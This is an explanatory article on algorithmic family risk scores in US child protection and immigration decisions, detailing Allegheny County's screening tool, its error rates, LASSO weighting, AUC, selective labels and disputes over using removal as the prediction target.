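# Algorithmic risk scores for families in child protection and immigration decisions

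## What is a family risk score, and which decisions use one?

A family risk score estimates how likely a future event is for a child, a family or an applicant. Software calculates the score from past records, and officials usually see it as a number or a tier. In child protection, the event is most often removal, in which a child leaves home for foster care, usually under a court order. In immigration, the event may be that investigators find a marriage to be a sham, or that a parent released from detention misses a hearing. An official then makes the decision, using the score as one piece of information among several.

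Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used such a score since August 2016 to help its staff decide which families to investigate. According to the county human services department's page about the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (AFST), nobody had used one like it in child welfare before. Supporters argue that scores direct scarce investigators to the children in most danger. Critics answer that a family's record often reflects poverty and earlier official attention, so a score based on that record brings more official attention to the same families. Much of that argument depends on which decision the score informs and who makes it.

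### From hotline call to foster care

In the United States a child protection case begins with a referral, a report to an agency that a child may be abused or neglected. Anyone may make one, and the law requires teachers, police officers, doctors and some others to do so when they suspect maltreatment. Professionals made 70.9 percent of the reports that agencies took up in fiscal year 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the annual federal statistics. *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical reading of the next year's statistics on the blog Child Welfare Monitor, quotes an estimate of 4,365,000 referrals for fiscal year 2024. The total was almost the same in 2023, when referrals concerned about 7.8 million children, roughly a tenth of all children in the country.

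Agency staff then decide whether to investigate the referral ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). According to the Kansas Office of the Child Advocate's *How the Child Welfare System Works*, staff usually screen out a referral because it contains too little information to follow up or describes a situation outside the state's legal definition of abuse and neglect. By Child Welfare Monitor's calculation, the share of referrals screened in fell from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024.

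*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how child protection reports are screened in one county where the two economists ran a trial. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning, each with about five social workers and at least one supervisor. One member looks up the family in a database while another types notes into a shared document. The team has the caller's allegation, the family's history with the agency and any criminal justice records, and it has minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Teams send one in about 30 percent of cases. Many of the families they screen out never learn that anyone reported them.

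FREOPP (2026), a think tank that favours the models, says most places that use a predictive score introduce it at this point. In Grimon and Mills's county, the teams could open a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen set of families. They didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the decisions.

A caseworker investigates the families who are screened in, starting within hours or days depending on the allegation. The caseworker visits the home and talks to the parents, people such as teachers and doctors, and the child, sometimes alone. The caseworker then decides whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) gives the test as a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that maltreatment more likely happened than not. Some agencies instead give lower-risk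 families a gentler "alternative response", in which a worker looks at what the family needs and makes no finding.

Agencies gave one response or the other to 40.6 of every 1,000 US children in fiscal year 2024, or about three million, and found 532,228 children to be victims. Both numbers depend on what states count and report. Pennsylvania leaves out of its federal returns the less serious neglect cases that it handles as "general protective services", and Child Welfare Monitor counts 176,496 of those reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 of the kind that the state does submit. The rate of confirmed victims ranges from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, a gap that reflects differences in law and practice more than differences among parents. Grimon and Mills cite an estimate that agencies investigate about 37 percent of US children before they reach adulthood.

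After the investigation, the caseworker may close the case, offer voluntary services such as drug treatment or parenting classes, or ask a juvenile court to order them. Children can receive services even if the agency doesn't find maltreatment. The *April 2026 Trauma Tip Sheet* (2026), from Pennsylvania's children's office (OCYF), reports that 880,436 children received services in fiscal year 2024 after an agency's response. Of these children, 583,698 had not been found to be victims, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA).

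Removing a child from the family is the most serious step an agency can take. If it believes a child is in immediate danger, it may remove the child while court proceedings are pending, and a judge then decides whether the separation continues. In other cases, the agency first asks a judge to order the removal. According to CWLA, 170,955 children entered foster care during fiscal year 2024, and 328,963 were in care on the last day of that fiscal year.

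Agencies can use scores in these later stages too. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees this field, lists actual or possible uses in supervising open investigations, monitoring families who receive services at home, assigning staff and matching children with foster carers. It lists no courtroom use. Jason Baron, a Duke University economist who studies the models, told the journalist Fox-Sowell (2025), in *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models*, that a high score means only that the model rates removal within two years as very likely, and is not an instruction to remove a child. That fairly describes the tool's formal role, but a score at the hotline still has some influence on who ends up in court, because a judge sees only the families whom somebody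 screened in.

### Rules, checklists and models

People use "algorithm" for tools that work quite differently. The simplest is a fixed rule, under which staff take a set action whenever a condition holds. Between June 2019 and July 2023, for example, Nebraska accepted every referral from a medical professional about a child aged five or under. Anyone can check whether staff followed such a rule, but it estimates nothing and treats a doctor's vague worry the same as an X-ray of a broken arm.

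With a points checklist, a worker answers set questions about the family, each answer carries a fixed number of points, and the total places the family in a tier. The best-known American example is Structured Decision Making, a set of forms for different stages of a case. Its risk assessment covers such things as earlier investigations and a parent's drug use, and rates the family from low to very high risk. Researchers usually derived the points from a statistical study of old cases, so a checklist score can also be a prediction.

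A predictive risk model uses past records to estimate how likely a future event is, without anyone filling in a form. Developers choose a training label, which is the recorded event the model learns to predict, and a computer calculates how much weight to give each item in the records. When a referral arrives, the software pulls the family's data and produces a score within seconds. The AFST, for instance, uses the county's data warehouse, which combines records from several public services.

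A checklist differs from a model mainly in who supplies the facts. A worker who already believes a family is dangerous can answer a borderline question to fit that belief, while a database entry is the same for every worker. But a worker can also record something learned on a home visit an hour ago. Grimon and Mills's score used past child welfare records that the teams could already look up, and about 30 percent of the children had no earlier history. ACF calls the manual tools slow, open to human error and of "minimal predictive accuracy", but it has an interest in that judgment because it is urging states to replace them.

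Predictive models remain rare in child protection. In December 2025, ACF met with 21 state and local agencies to discuss them, and Fox-Sowell reported that only four of the states represented had counties that used one: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. She also named Los Angeles County and New York City as users. Oregon's place on the list is doubtful, since Grimon and Mills cite 2022 news coverage of the state dropping its tool. Idaho planned a pilot for January 2026 and a statewide launch that March. More agencies may adopt these models, because the federal government offered states $6 million for such systems in May 2026, according to StateScoop.

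### Immigration decisions that join or divide families

Immigration authorities use all three kinds of tool, in decisions where the family often carries the burden of proof. A couple applying for a partner visa must show that their relationship is genuine. In the United States, the citizen or permanent resident files a petition, an immigration officer examines it and may interview the couple, and a consular officer decides on the visa if the partner lives abroad. Some countries, including Britain, also set a minimum income, which is a fixed rule. Risk scores can be used for triage, in which software sorts applications into streams that receive more or less scrutiny before any officer opens the file. A genuine couple in the high-scrutiny stream may eventually get their visa but spend extra months apart.

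Checks for sham marriages happen before the wedding. In Britain, registrars must send the Home Office, the interior ministry, many of the marriage notices that involve a foreign partner without settled status. The ministry can extend the waiting period from 28 to 70 days while it investigates. A score can determine which couples are investigated, and an official decides whether the marriage is a sham.

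When US immigration officers arrest a parent, they decide whether to detain the parent or set conditions for release, and in some cases an immigration judge reviews the decision. A tool can rate how likely the parent is to abscond or endanger the public. It does not predict what will happen to the children, though that may be the largest consequence of the decision.

Children who reach the US border without a parent go to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the federal health department. Its staff look for a sponsor, typically a parent or another relative, run background checks, sometimes arrange a home visit, and approve or refuse the release. A score could rate the sponsor or the placement. The release decision resembles child protection more closely than the others do, since officials must weigh a longer separation against the risk of releasing a child to an unsafe adult.

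### Counting the mistakes

All of these tools make errors, and the argument about them depends on a few measures that are easy to confuse. For example, an invented agency receives 1,000 referrals, and 70 of the families will have a child removed over the next two years. The agency flags the 200 families with the highest scores, and 45 of the 70 are among them.

| | Child later removed | No removal | Total |
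|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 775 | 800 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the predicted event is in a group, here 70 in 1,000, or 7 percent. The threshold is the score above which the agency flags a family. The other measures come from different rows and columns of the table:

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
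| Precision | Of the flagged families, how many saw a removal? | 45 ÷ 200 | 22.5% |
| False negative rate | Of the families with a removal, how many did the tool miss? | 25 ÷ 70 | 36% |
| False positive rate | Of the families without a removal, how many did it flag all the same? | 155 ÷ 930 | 17% |

A developer could truthfully tell the county council that flagged families are about seven times as likely as the rest to have a child removed (22.5 percent against 3.1 percent), and a parents' lawyer could truthfully add that more than three in four flags are wrong. The tool is still much better than chance, since flagging 200 families at random would have caught about 14 of the 70 removals.

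Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the agency flags only the top 100 families and catches 30 of the 70. Precision rises to 30 percent and the false positive rate falls to about 8 percent, but the tool misses 57 percent of the removals. The base rate matters as much, because when removals are rare, even a decent model produces mostly false alarms. If only 20 families in 1,000 were heading for a removal and the two error rates stayed as in the table, the tool would flag about 13 of them along with 163 others, and precision would drop to roughly 7 percent.

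A tool is calibrated if cases with the same score have the predicted event equally often, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that among families with a score of 20, 30 in 100 from one ethnic group have a child removed, compared with 15 in 100 from another. The same score then indicates a different level of risk in each group, and a worker who treats the two groups alike overstates the danger in the second.

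A wrong flag affects a family only if workers act on it. A family without serious problems then gets a visit from a stranger with legal powers, questions to the child's school and doctor, and a record that may count in the next score. The investigation also takes up staff time that agencies don't have to spare. At worst, the flag contributes to a needless separation. Lance McCleve, who oversees Idaho's project, told Fox-Sowell that foster care is "traumatic for children" and disruptive for families. According to a United Nations report that Fox-Sowell cites, more than 75 percent of US removals rest on allegations of neglect, many of them tied to poor housing, food insecurity or lack of medical care.

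A missed case can leave a child in danger. The Children's Bureau estimates that 2,000 children died of abuse or neglect in fiscal year 2023. Using California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children whom an agency confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier referral that nobody investigated.

In immigration, a wrong flag may keep a genuine couple apart or detain a parent who would have come to every hearing. A missed case may mean that a sham marriage is approved or a child is released to someone who exploits them. No formula determines how many needless investigations are worth one child found in time, so whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, knowingly or not.

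## How is a child protection score calculated?

Allegheny County's threshold is a score of 18 out of 20. In a hypothetical case, scoring begins when a neighbour calls the hotline to report that a mother keeps leaving her two-year-old son and nine-year-old daughter alone in a flat without heating.

State staff classify the report before anyone scores it. Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect, so the score plays no part in those cases. They made up 17 percent of the county's reports in 2015, according to *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017). Rhema Vaithianathan, of Auckland University of Technology, led the team that built the AFST, and she, her colleagues and the county wrote most of the documents that describe how it works. The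 county can choose whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. The neighbour's report is one of these, so it goes to a screener.

### From the phone call to the estimate

The screener questions the neighbour, adds anyone else who lives in the flat, and matches each name against the county's data warehouse. Under the procedure the developers set out in 2017, the screener next rates the family's risk and safety without the tool, then runs the AFST and discusses the case with a supervisor. Screeners could read the same records before the tool existed, but the developers complained that the county couldn't tell whether staff used them consistently. For example, a father's criminal record might sway the decision about one child and go unnoticed in the next case.

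The software gathers records on everybody in the referral, including the parents, the alleged perpetrator, other adults in the home and all the children. Version 2 of the tool, described in an April 2019 methodology report by Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, drew on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health (mental health and addiction treatment) and birth records. The developers turned these into 451 variables for each child and gave weight to 126 of them. Some are unsurprising, such as the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 or 365 days, or the months a parent spent in the county jail. Others are less obvious, such as the mother's smoking before pregnancy, the neighbourhood's poverty rate, and whether the referral came in the morning.

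The model then estimates, for each child, the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It includes children not listed as victims, because frontline staff told the developers that the choice of whom to record as a victim was somewhat arbitrary.

### What the weights do

The AFST uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. Each fact about the child has a weight, which is positive if the fact is associated with more removals and negative if it is associated with fewer. The software adds the relevant weights to a starting value to get a total, *z*, then converts *z* into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The weights and family facts below are invented.

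| Fact in the records | Weight | Boy, aged 2 | Girl, aged 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Each earlier referral of the child in the past year | +0.4 | +0.8 (two) | +0.4 (one) |
| Alleged perpetrator has been in the county jail | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Child aged 1 or 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Medicaid paid for the child's birth | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total (*z*) | | −0.8 | −1.8 |
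| Estimated chance of removal | | 31% | 14% |

Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. A weight changes the odds of a removal, which are the chance of a removal divided by the chance of none. A weight of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so the boy's two earlier referrals together slightly more than double his odds.

The actual weights come from past cases. For Version 2, the developers used 45,801 records of children whose referrals the county had investigated between April 2010 and July 2014, fitting the model on about 70 percent of them and testing it on the rest. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded removals most probable. With 451 overlapping variables and a limited number of removals, it also fits coincidences that won't recur.

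The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) guards against this by charging for weights. It minimises

prediction error + λ × (the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs)

where λ sets the price. A variable keeps some weight only if it reduces the error by more than the weight costs. Suppose ordinary regression had given the four facts in the table weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and had also given 0.08 to the day of the week. If the variables don't overlap, the penalty works roughly like a flat deduction. Taking 0.1 off each leaves the weights in the table and removes the day of the week altogether. A higher λ would leave fewer variables with smaller weights.

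To choose λ, the developers split the training records into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and checked it on the tenth, repeating this until they had checked it on every part. They kept the value of λ with which the model best ranked children who were later removed above children who weren't.

When two variables carry much the same information, the LASSO often keeps one and drops the other, so the variables it keeps aren't necessarily causes. A birth paid for by Medicaid, for example, doesn't endanger a child. The county has published the names of the variables and gives out the weights on request.

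### What the screener sees

The software next turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 percent of the children's records, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5 percent with the highest predicted risk. The score shows how a child ranks against others, not how much danger the child is in. In the example, the boy's 31 percent might give him a score of 18, and the girl's 14 percent might give her a 13. Even with an 18, the boy is more than twice as likely to stay at home as to be removed.

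The screener sees one result for the whole household, based on the highest score. For most referrals, the result is that score, shown on a bar that runs from green to red. At either end of the scale, the software shows a label and a default decision instead of the score.

The boy's score of 18 triggers the high-risk protocol, which applies when the highest score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under. (The county's 2024 account gives the age as under 16.) The screen shows a high-risk label, and the referral goes to investigation by default unless a supervisor approves screening it out and documents the reason. In the 2019 report, this protocol covered 24 percent of referrals.

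The low-risk protocol, which recommends screening out a referral, began in November 2018 for families with a top score below 11 and no child under 12. It covered about 4 percent of referrals. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that in October 2019 the county extended it to families with a top score of 12 or less and no child aged 6 or under. A screener can still send such a family for investigation without a supervisor's approval. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) listed the same score limits for both protocols in April 2024, and added that supervisors regularly override the defaults.

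The invented family could never have met the low-risk conditions, whatever its scores, because the boy is two.

### Three versions

| | Version 1, August 2016 | Version 2, November 2018 | Version 3, July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted event | Removal; another referral | Removal | Removal |
| Method | Regression, 112 weighted variables | LASSO, 126 weighted variables | LASSO |
| High-score default | "Mandatory screen-in", with supervisor override | High-risk protocol | High-risk protocol |
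| Low-score default | None | Low-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol, widened October 2019 |

Version 1 had two models. One estimated the chance of removal if the county investigated, and the other the chance of a new referral if it didn't. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. The developers dropped the re-referral model because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same thing. They added that Black families are most over-represented at the referral stage, so a model of future referrals overstates their share. Screeners also found that the removal model's high scores better matched their own sense of which cases needed investigating. When the team compared both models with hospital injury records, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model.

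Dropping the re-referral model had a drawback, because it was the half of the tool that dealt with families nobody had investigated. A screener has to consider what will happen to the children if nobody visits. The removal model was trained only on investigated families, so its estimate for a family the screener would otherwise leave alone is an extrapolation.

The developers changed the method to rank children more accurately. For Version 1, they had discarded variables that fell below a statistical cut-off, refitted the model on 50 random samples, and applied a second cut-off. They called both cut-offs rather arbitrary. In 2017 they wanted to add a random forest, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, because it seemed to find many more of the children who were later removed from home. But they couldn't explain to staff why the forest gave one person a higher score than another.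 By 2019 they had corrected a flaw that let siblings be split between the training and test data, and the forest now ranked children no better than the LASSO. The LASSO clearly beat ordinary logistic regression in their tests, and they preferred it to the forest because a set of weights is easier to install, check and repair.

Version 1 used records of cash welfare and food assistance. The developers later removed them because the county's current records no longer matched those in the training data. They also removed most of the detailed mental health and addiction variables after changes in how the diagnoses were classified, and added birth records once the data warehouse received them regularly.

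Version 2 also added the allegation itself to the score's inputs. Screeners trained on Version 1 were told that the score reflected nothing about the current call, so that it would supplement what they had just heard. The developers changed this because screeners relied heavily on allegations and might not trust a score that left them out. As a result, a screener who is alarmed by an allegation may now take a high score as independent support, even though the allegation helped produce it.

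Version 3 followed another change in the available data, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still described it as the latest version in a paper they revised in May 2026. The county kept changing the model and the rules around it together, so it is hard to credit either one with any later improvement. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) date the full introduction of the LASSO tool to 27 October 2019 and warn that they could not fully separate its effects from those of the accompanying changes in policy and practice.

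### Choices a builder cannot avoid

Ideally, a model would learn from records showing which referred children came to harm when nobody investigated or helped them. No such records exist, and collecting them would be indefensible. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore looked for another outcome to predict. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare. In almost five years, only 21 referred children died or nearly died more than 50 days after the call. Maltreatment findings were not very meaningfully defined in Pennsylvania's neglect cases. They chose removal from the home, which is serious, appears in the records and requires a decision by a court as well as a caseworker.

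Critics object that removal shows how an agency and a judge responded to a family, which may differ from what happened to the child. If officials removed children from some kinds of family too readily, the model will give similar families higher scores. The developers accept that this concern is valid, but respond that the scores also rise with hospital visits for injuries, which the model wasn't trained to predict. The county has not always distinguished removal from harm. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the model as predicting foster care placement, but the department's current page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm within two years".

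The choice of data is disputed more sharply, because public agencies hold more records about people who depend on them. The warehouse has no record of a mother's visits to a private therapist, but it does record treatment paid for by Medicaid, and Version 2 counted whether each person had ever received such treatment. The model sets most variables to zero when the underlying records are missing, so a family whose troubles no county office has recorded can look like a family with none. In the invented example, if a private insurer had paid for the boy's birth, his estimate would fall from 31 to 25 percent. That might lower his score to 17, and the screener would then see a number and no default, though nothing in the home was different.

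Defenders of using the wider data argue that screeners already have lawful access to these records, that a parent's recent jail term or addiction may matter a great deal to a toddler, and that ignoring it protects nobody. They can also point out that removing one variable achieves little if others carry the same information. The developers left race out of the AFST after finding that it hardly improved the predictions. Black children made up 51 percent of Version 1's mandatory group without race in the model and 56 percent with it, and the developers warned that criminal records and other variables still brought in race indirectly. Many people outside the agency want stricter limits on the data. In discussion groups summarised in the county's 2024 brief, parents, lawyers and social workers said that such models should not use demographic facts or postcodes, and some would have preferred to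 give the money to families. The county replied that these concerns did not appear justified.

The tool scores every child but shows only the highest score, because caseworkers investigate whole households. An average could hide one child in serious danger among three who are safe. But a family with more children has more chances of a high score, and the history of one child or adult in the home can lead to an investigation of the whole household. This probably helps explain why the top three scores cover 15 percent of children's records but put 24 percent of referrals in the high-risk protocol.

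The county also had to decide how much a score should influence screeners' decisions. It set the original threshold to include as many families as possible with a recorded child death or near-death from maltreatment, and 49 percent of those families fell in the mandatory group. Most of the deaths and near-deaths had happened before the referral or at about the same time, so the figure shows that the score identifies families with grave histories. It is little help in estimating how many deaths an investigation could have prevented. Defaults make decisions more uniform, and a label saves busy screeners from interpreting a number, but it also hides the difference between an 18 and a 20. Screeners told researchers that they didn't know which data produced the result, and some reran the tool with slightly altered details to find out.

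Investigators never see the score. The developers feared that an investigator who knew a family had scored 20 would mistake ordinary mess for neglect, so they trained staff not to pass scores on. A high score can therefore lead to an investigation without directly influencing its findings. An investigator who knows the rules can still guess that a vague complaint probably came with a high score.

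### Hello Baby

The same developers built a second model from the same data warehouse, for families nobody has reported. The county launched Hello Baby in September 2020 to offer help to parents of newborns, and uses the model to decide who gets the most intensive offer. In more than half of the county's deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment, no one had referred the family beforehand, so a hotline tool could not have helped. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) also found that only 15 percent of children born in the county received any preventive service, and that most families in home-visiting programmes were not those with the greatest needs.

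The developers took 52,520 births from 2012 to 2015 and used the LASSO to predict whether a child would be removed from home before their third birthday. They started with 459 variables, and the LASSO gave a weight to 59 of them. The 5 percent of families with the highest scores go into a priority tier, in which a social worker and a family engagement specialist offer help with needs ranging from nappies to avoiding eviction until the child turns three. About a quarter of families get a call or visit from a neighbourhood family centre. The rest can use a website, a helpline and a texting service, which are open to all families.

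The developers were stricter about using public-service records than they had been with the AFST. They excluded all mental health and addiction records because the warehouse held them only for publicly insured patients, and using them might have biased the model against those patients. They kept jail and court records, reasoning that rich and poor go through the same courts. However, their candidate variables included months spent in housing supported by the local housing authorities, which is open only to low-income households.

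A mistake also does less harm to the family in Hello Baby, where a wrong flag leads to an offer that the parents can decline, than at the hotline, where it can lead to an investigation. About four in five of the priority children in the test data were not removed from home by age three. The developers worry mainly that a wrong flag uses up a place that another family needed.

Some parents are still uneasy that the county contacts them because of a predicted risk that their child will be placed in foster care. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby*, the county promised not to keep the scores on file, use them for any child welfare purpose, or report a family for refusing. But the staff who visit must by law report any abuse or neglect they see. The developers cite research suggesting that such visits lead to few additional reports, and the county has trained staff to avoid unnecessary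 reports.

Parents must consent before they receive any of the more intensive services, but the county calculates a score unless they object. Mothers receive a postcard at the hospital that they can return to opt out, and the county runs the model six weeks after the birth (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025, *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*).

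## How accurate are the scores, and what do they predict?

Developers usually summarize a model's accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of events that the model correctly flags against its false positive rate, at every possible threshold. For a model that predicts foster care placement, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who later went into care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home.

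Suppose two children who went into care had scores of 19 and 12, and three who stayed at home had 15, 8 and 5. Matching each child who went into care with each child who stayed at home makes six pairs. The child who went into care has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Allegheny County DHS reported an AUC of 0.76 for Version 2 of the AFST, compared with 0.64 for ordinary logistic regression on the same data. It also conceded that wrongly splitting siblings between the training and test data had inflated the AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 published for Version 1. For comparison, *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of six tools that American courts use before trial, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

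One child welfare model seems to do far better. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national system in the Southern Cone, the southernmost part of South America, with an AUC of 0.94. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, and cannot name the country because of confidentiality terms. The table compares that system with the AFST and includes counts calculated from the published rates.

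| Per 10,000 cases | AFST high-risk flag | Southern Cone alert |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Cases with the predicted event | 2,110 | 30 |
| Flagged, and the event happened | 1,130 | 22 |
| Flagged, and it didn't | 1,250 | 478 |
| Precision | 48% | about 4% |
| False negative rate | 46% | 27% |

The model with the higher AUC has by far the lower precision. AUC compares one child who experiences the event with one who doesn't, so it doesn't depend on how common the event is. In the Southern Cone system, the event happens to about 3 children in 1,000, and the software flags the 5 percent with the highest scores. It wrongly flags fewer than 5 percent of the children who won't experience the event, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than twenty to one.

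The two AUCs also come from tasks of different difficulty. The Southern Cone model scores children across the population, and most of them were never close to being taken from their parents, so many pairs are easy to rank. The AFST figures cover only families that the county investigated after a report. These families are much more alike, so they are harder to rank.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that a caseworker might set aside an unflagged child because the model is "94 percent accurate". The model missed about one in four of the children who were separated from their families. Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can mislead even more. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that used insurance claims to detect abuse and neglect in children aged ten and under. It classified 74.8 percent of the children correctly, but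 it flagged more than 90 percent of those with no recorded maltreatment.

### Harm, the agency's reaction and the benefit of a visit

A good AUC for removals shows only that a model ranks children well by how likely they are to be removed from home. A screener deciding whether to send an investigator has more need to know whether the child will come to harm and whether a visit would help. A child may be in serious danger but unlikely to be removed because no agency has noticed the family, while another may be safe but live in a district where caseworkers remove children readily. A newborn whose parents need a cot and a place on a drug programme might also gain more from a visit than a teenager at higher risk whose family has turned down every offer. The benefit of a visit is the difference between what would happen with it and what would happen without it, and nobody can observe both for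 the same child.

This gap in the records causes the problem of selective labels, in which an outcome is visible only for cases where officials made a particular decision. Suppose an agency gets 100 reports about babies whose mothers have postnatal depression. Investigators visit 80 of the families and arrange treatment, and 4 of those babies come to harm. Nobody visits the other 20, and 8 of those babies come to harm. The overall rate of harm is 12 percent, so a model trained on all 100 records would rate such families as fairly safe. But the rate among the unvisited families is 40 percent. If screeners trust the model and stop sending investigators, families will lose the help that was protecting their babies.

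Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. The usual remedy is to train the model only on cases that received the decision in question, here the 20 families nobody visited. This works if the records include everything that both swayed the screeners and affected the outcome, so that visited and unvisited families with identical records face the same risk. Some families of every kind must also have gone unvisited. The first condition is doubtful at a hotline, because much of what a screener hears in the caller's voice and the details of the story never reaches a database.

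Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty in their 2017 report on the AFST, since screeners had sent only about half of the referred children for investigation. Of the investigated children, 13 percent were in foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out. Screeners may have been good at spotting danger, but an investigation is also the usual route to a removal, so some of the gap would exist even if they had chosen at random. The developers dealt with this by training the removal model only on investigated children, which leaves open what will happen to children who are not investigated.

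Newer tools can make the same mistake. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk models in child welfare, healthcare and employment, using seven versions of the prompt. The child welfare task was to predict what would happen to children without an investigation. On that task, with no hint in the prompt, none of the six models tested in August 2026 corrected for past screening decisions. Five newer models did so in 23 percent of their responses, and in another 57 percent they mentioned the problem but wrote code that ignored it. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the code was right 99 to 100 percent of the time. For the newer models, a plain description of how the decisions affected outcomes was nearly always enough. These systems can therefore produce a sound model for an analyst who already understands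 selective labels, but other analysts may get a flawed model with a caveat that wrongly reassures them.

### The dispute over removal as a label

Critics of the AFST say that a model trained on removals learns to predict the agency's usual decisions. If those decisions followed a perfectly regular pattern, the model could have an AUC close to 1 whether or not the removals protected anybody. Grimon and Mills report that most of the predictive power of the model in their Colorado trial comes from the household's past contact with child protection. This finding is equally consistent with the critics' account, since officials watch some families more closely than others, and with the developers' account, since dangerous homes often stay dangerous and generate repeated reports.

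The AFST also doesn't match the screeners' own task, because it predicts foster care as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment, while child welfare workers concentrate on whether the child is safe now (*AI Mismatches*, 2025). Vaithianathan and colleagues chose the long-term focus deliberately, borrowing the idea from hospitals, where a readmission score prompts a doctor to look beyond the immediate crisis.

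The developers defend using removal as the label because it is among the most serious steps an agency can take and, in Version 2, also requires a court order. The court's role makes the label partly independent of the agency, but judges hear only the cases the agency brings and rely largely on evidence its caseworkers collected.

The Southern Cone system is a clearer example of a badly chosen label. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for family policy. The audit report, delivered in March 2020, was never published, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the audit six years later without naming the country. The model uses 280 variables on 3.9 million children from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Each month it generates priority lists for local childhood offices. The developers tried five candidate labels and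 chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it best. The score therefore estimated how close a child was to an administrative intervention, although officials described it as a measure of the child's vulnerability. Many children whose rights are gravely violated never enter such a programme, because places run out, a judge decides otherwise or the case never reaches the agency.

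The audit also found that the system flagged children with national citizenship 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard infer that migrant children were under-recorded, since many have no national identification number, and that the model was least able to identify children in a group plausibly in greater danger. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction, and predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no parental information, although the developers had left both groups out of the training data.

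These findings need some caution, partly because the report is still secret and outsiders can't check them. Eticas had publicly predicted before its audit that the system would work as a poverty detector, and the 2026 paper is an argument for funding more audits. A gap in flag rates between groups doesn't prove error, since their real risk may differ. The strongest evidence is the account of how the developers picked the label, because it doesn't depend on any statistical comparison.

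### The check against hospital records

The developers can best answer the charge that the score predicts the agency's habits by testing it against something the agency doesn't control. Vaithianathan and colleagues worked with two doctors at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh to link the county's referrals from 2010 to 2016 with the hospital's emergency visits and admissions from 2002 to 2015. About a quarter of the 64,371 referred children appeared in the hospital's records.

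| Hospital visit or admission for | Children whose highest score was 1 | Children whose highest score was 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | 17 |
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | 21 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

Injuries from violence and self-harm rise steeply with the score, while injuries from ordinary falls rise only slightly, as one would hope from a measure of danger at home. But the comparison used each child's highest score at any time and counted injuries from before and after the referral. An assault that brought a child to hospital may have prompted the referral, which then added to the records that raise later scores.

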